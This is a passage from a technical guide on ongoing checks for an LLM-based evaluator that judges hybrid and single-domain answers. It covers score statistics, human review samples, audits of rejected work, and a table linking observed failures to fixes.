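A test set covers only the combinations its writers thought of, so checks have to continue once the evaluator is running. The simplest check is to compare the mean score, spread of scores and rejection rate for hybrid and single-domain work each month. With 200 hybrid answers, 2,000 single-domain answers and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a gap in means of more than about 0.22 is unlikely to be chance, though it could still reflect weaker answers rather than unfair marking. A sudden change in the gap is more informative than the gap itself, particularly if it follows a change of model or prompt.

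Human reviewers need a random sample of accepted answers large enough to include rare errors. If 1% of accepted hybrid answers contain a serious error, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample has to come only from hybrid work. If 5% of traffic is hybrid, 300 answers drawn from all traffic would include only about 15 hybrid ones. Reviewers also need a smaller sample of answers that the router labelled single-domain, because the hybrid statistics leave out any hybrid work the router missed.

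Rejected work needs the same attention. Liu and colleagues began their audit after analysts who read the rejected queries kept finding good ones that the judge had turned down for unsound reasons. But a sample of suspicious cases exaggerates how often a judge fails, so it should supplement the random sample rather than replace it.

If rejected advice could hurt someone, the operator can't release it to see what happens, so checking the rejection means having experts reread the advice. A funder can go further and track whether rejected projects found money elsewhere and what they produced. It could also fund a few random proposals from just below the cutoff and compare how the hybrid and single-field ones turn out.

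### Which result calls for which change

The operator should set aside about a third of the cases at the start and use them only to confirm a fix, because repeated adjustments can fit an evaluator to the cases it has already seen. Most failures point to a particular part of the system:

| Result | Change to make |
|---|---|
| Catches errors within each field but misses integration errors | Add integration criteria and a judge that reads the whole answer with both fields' guidance |
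| Does much better when a person assigns the judges | Lower the router's threshold for calling a second field, or retrain it on hybrid questions |
| Misses errors in one field | Give that field's judge the official guidance; replace the judge if that fails |
| A judge identifies the error but the answer still passes | Make that criterion compulsory, or change the aggregation rule |
| Rejects many correct versions | Read the judges' reasons, correct the prompt or rubric, then reconsider the pass marks |
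| Marks fall when a relevant passage from the other field is present | Tell specialists not to penalise material outside their part |
| Experts disagree about the same criterion | Rewrite it; if they still disagree, send those answers to a person |
| A newer model catches fewer planted errors | Keep the old judge |
| Hybrid scores shift but results on the test set don't | Look for a change in the incoming work and add new cases to match it |
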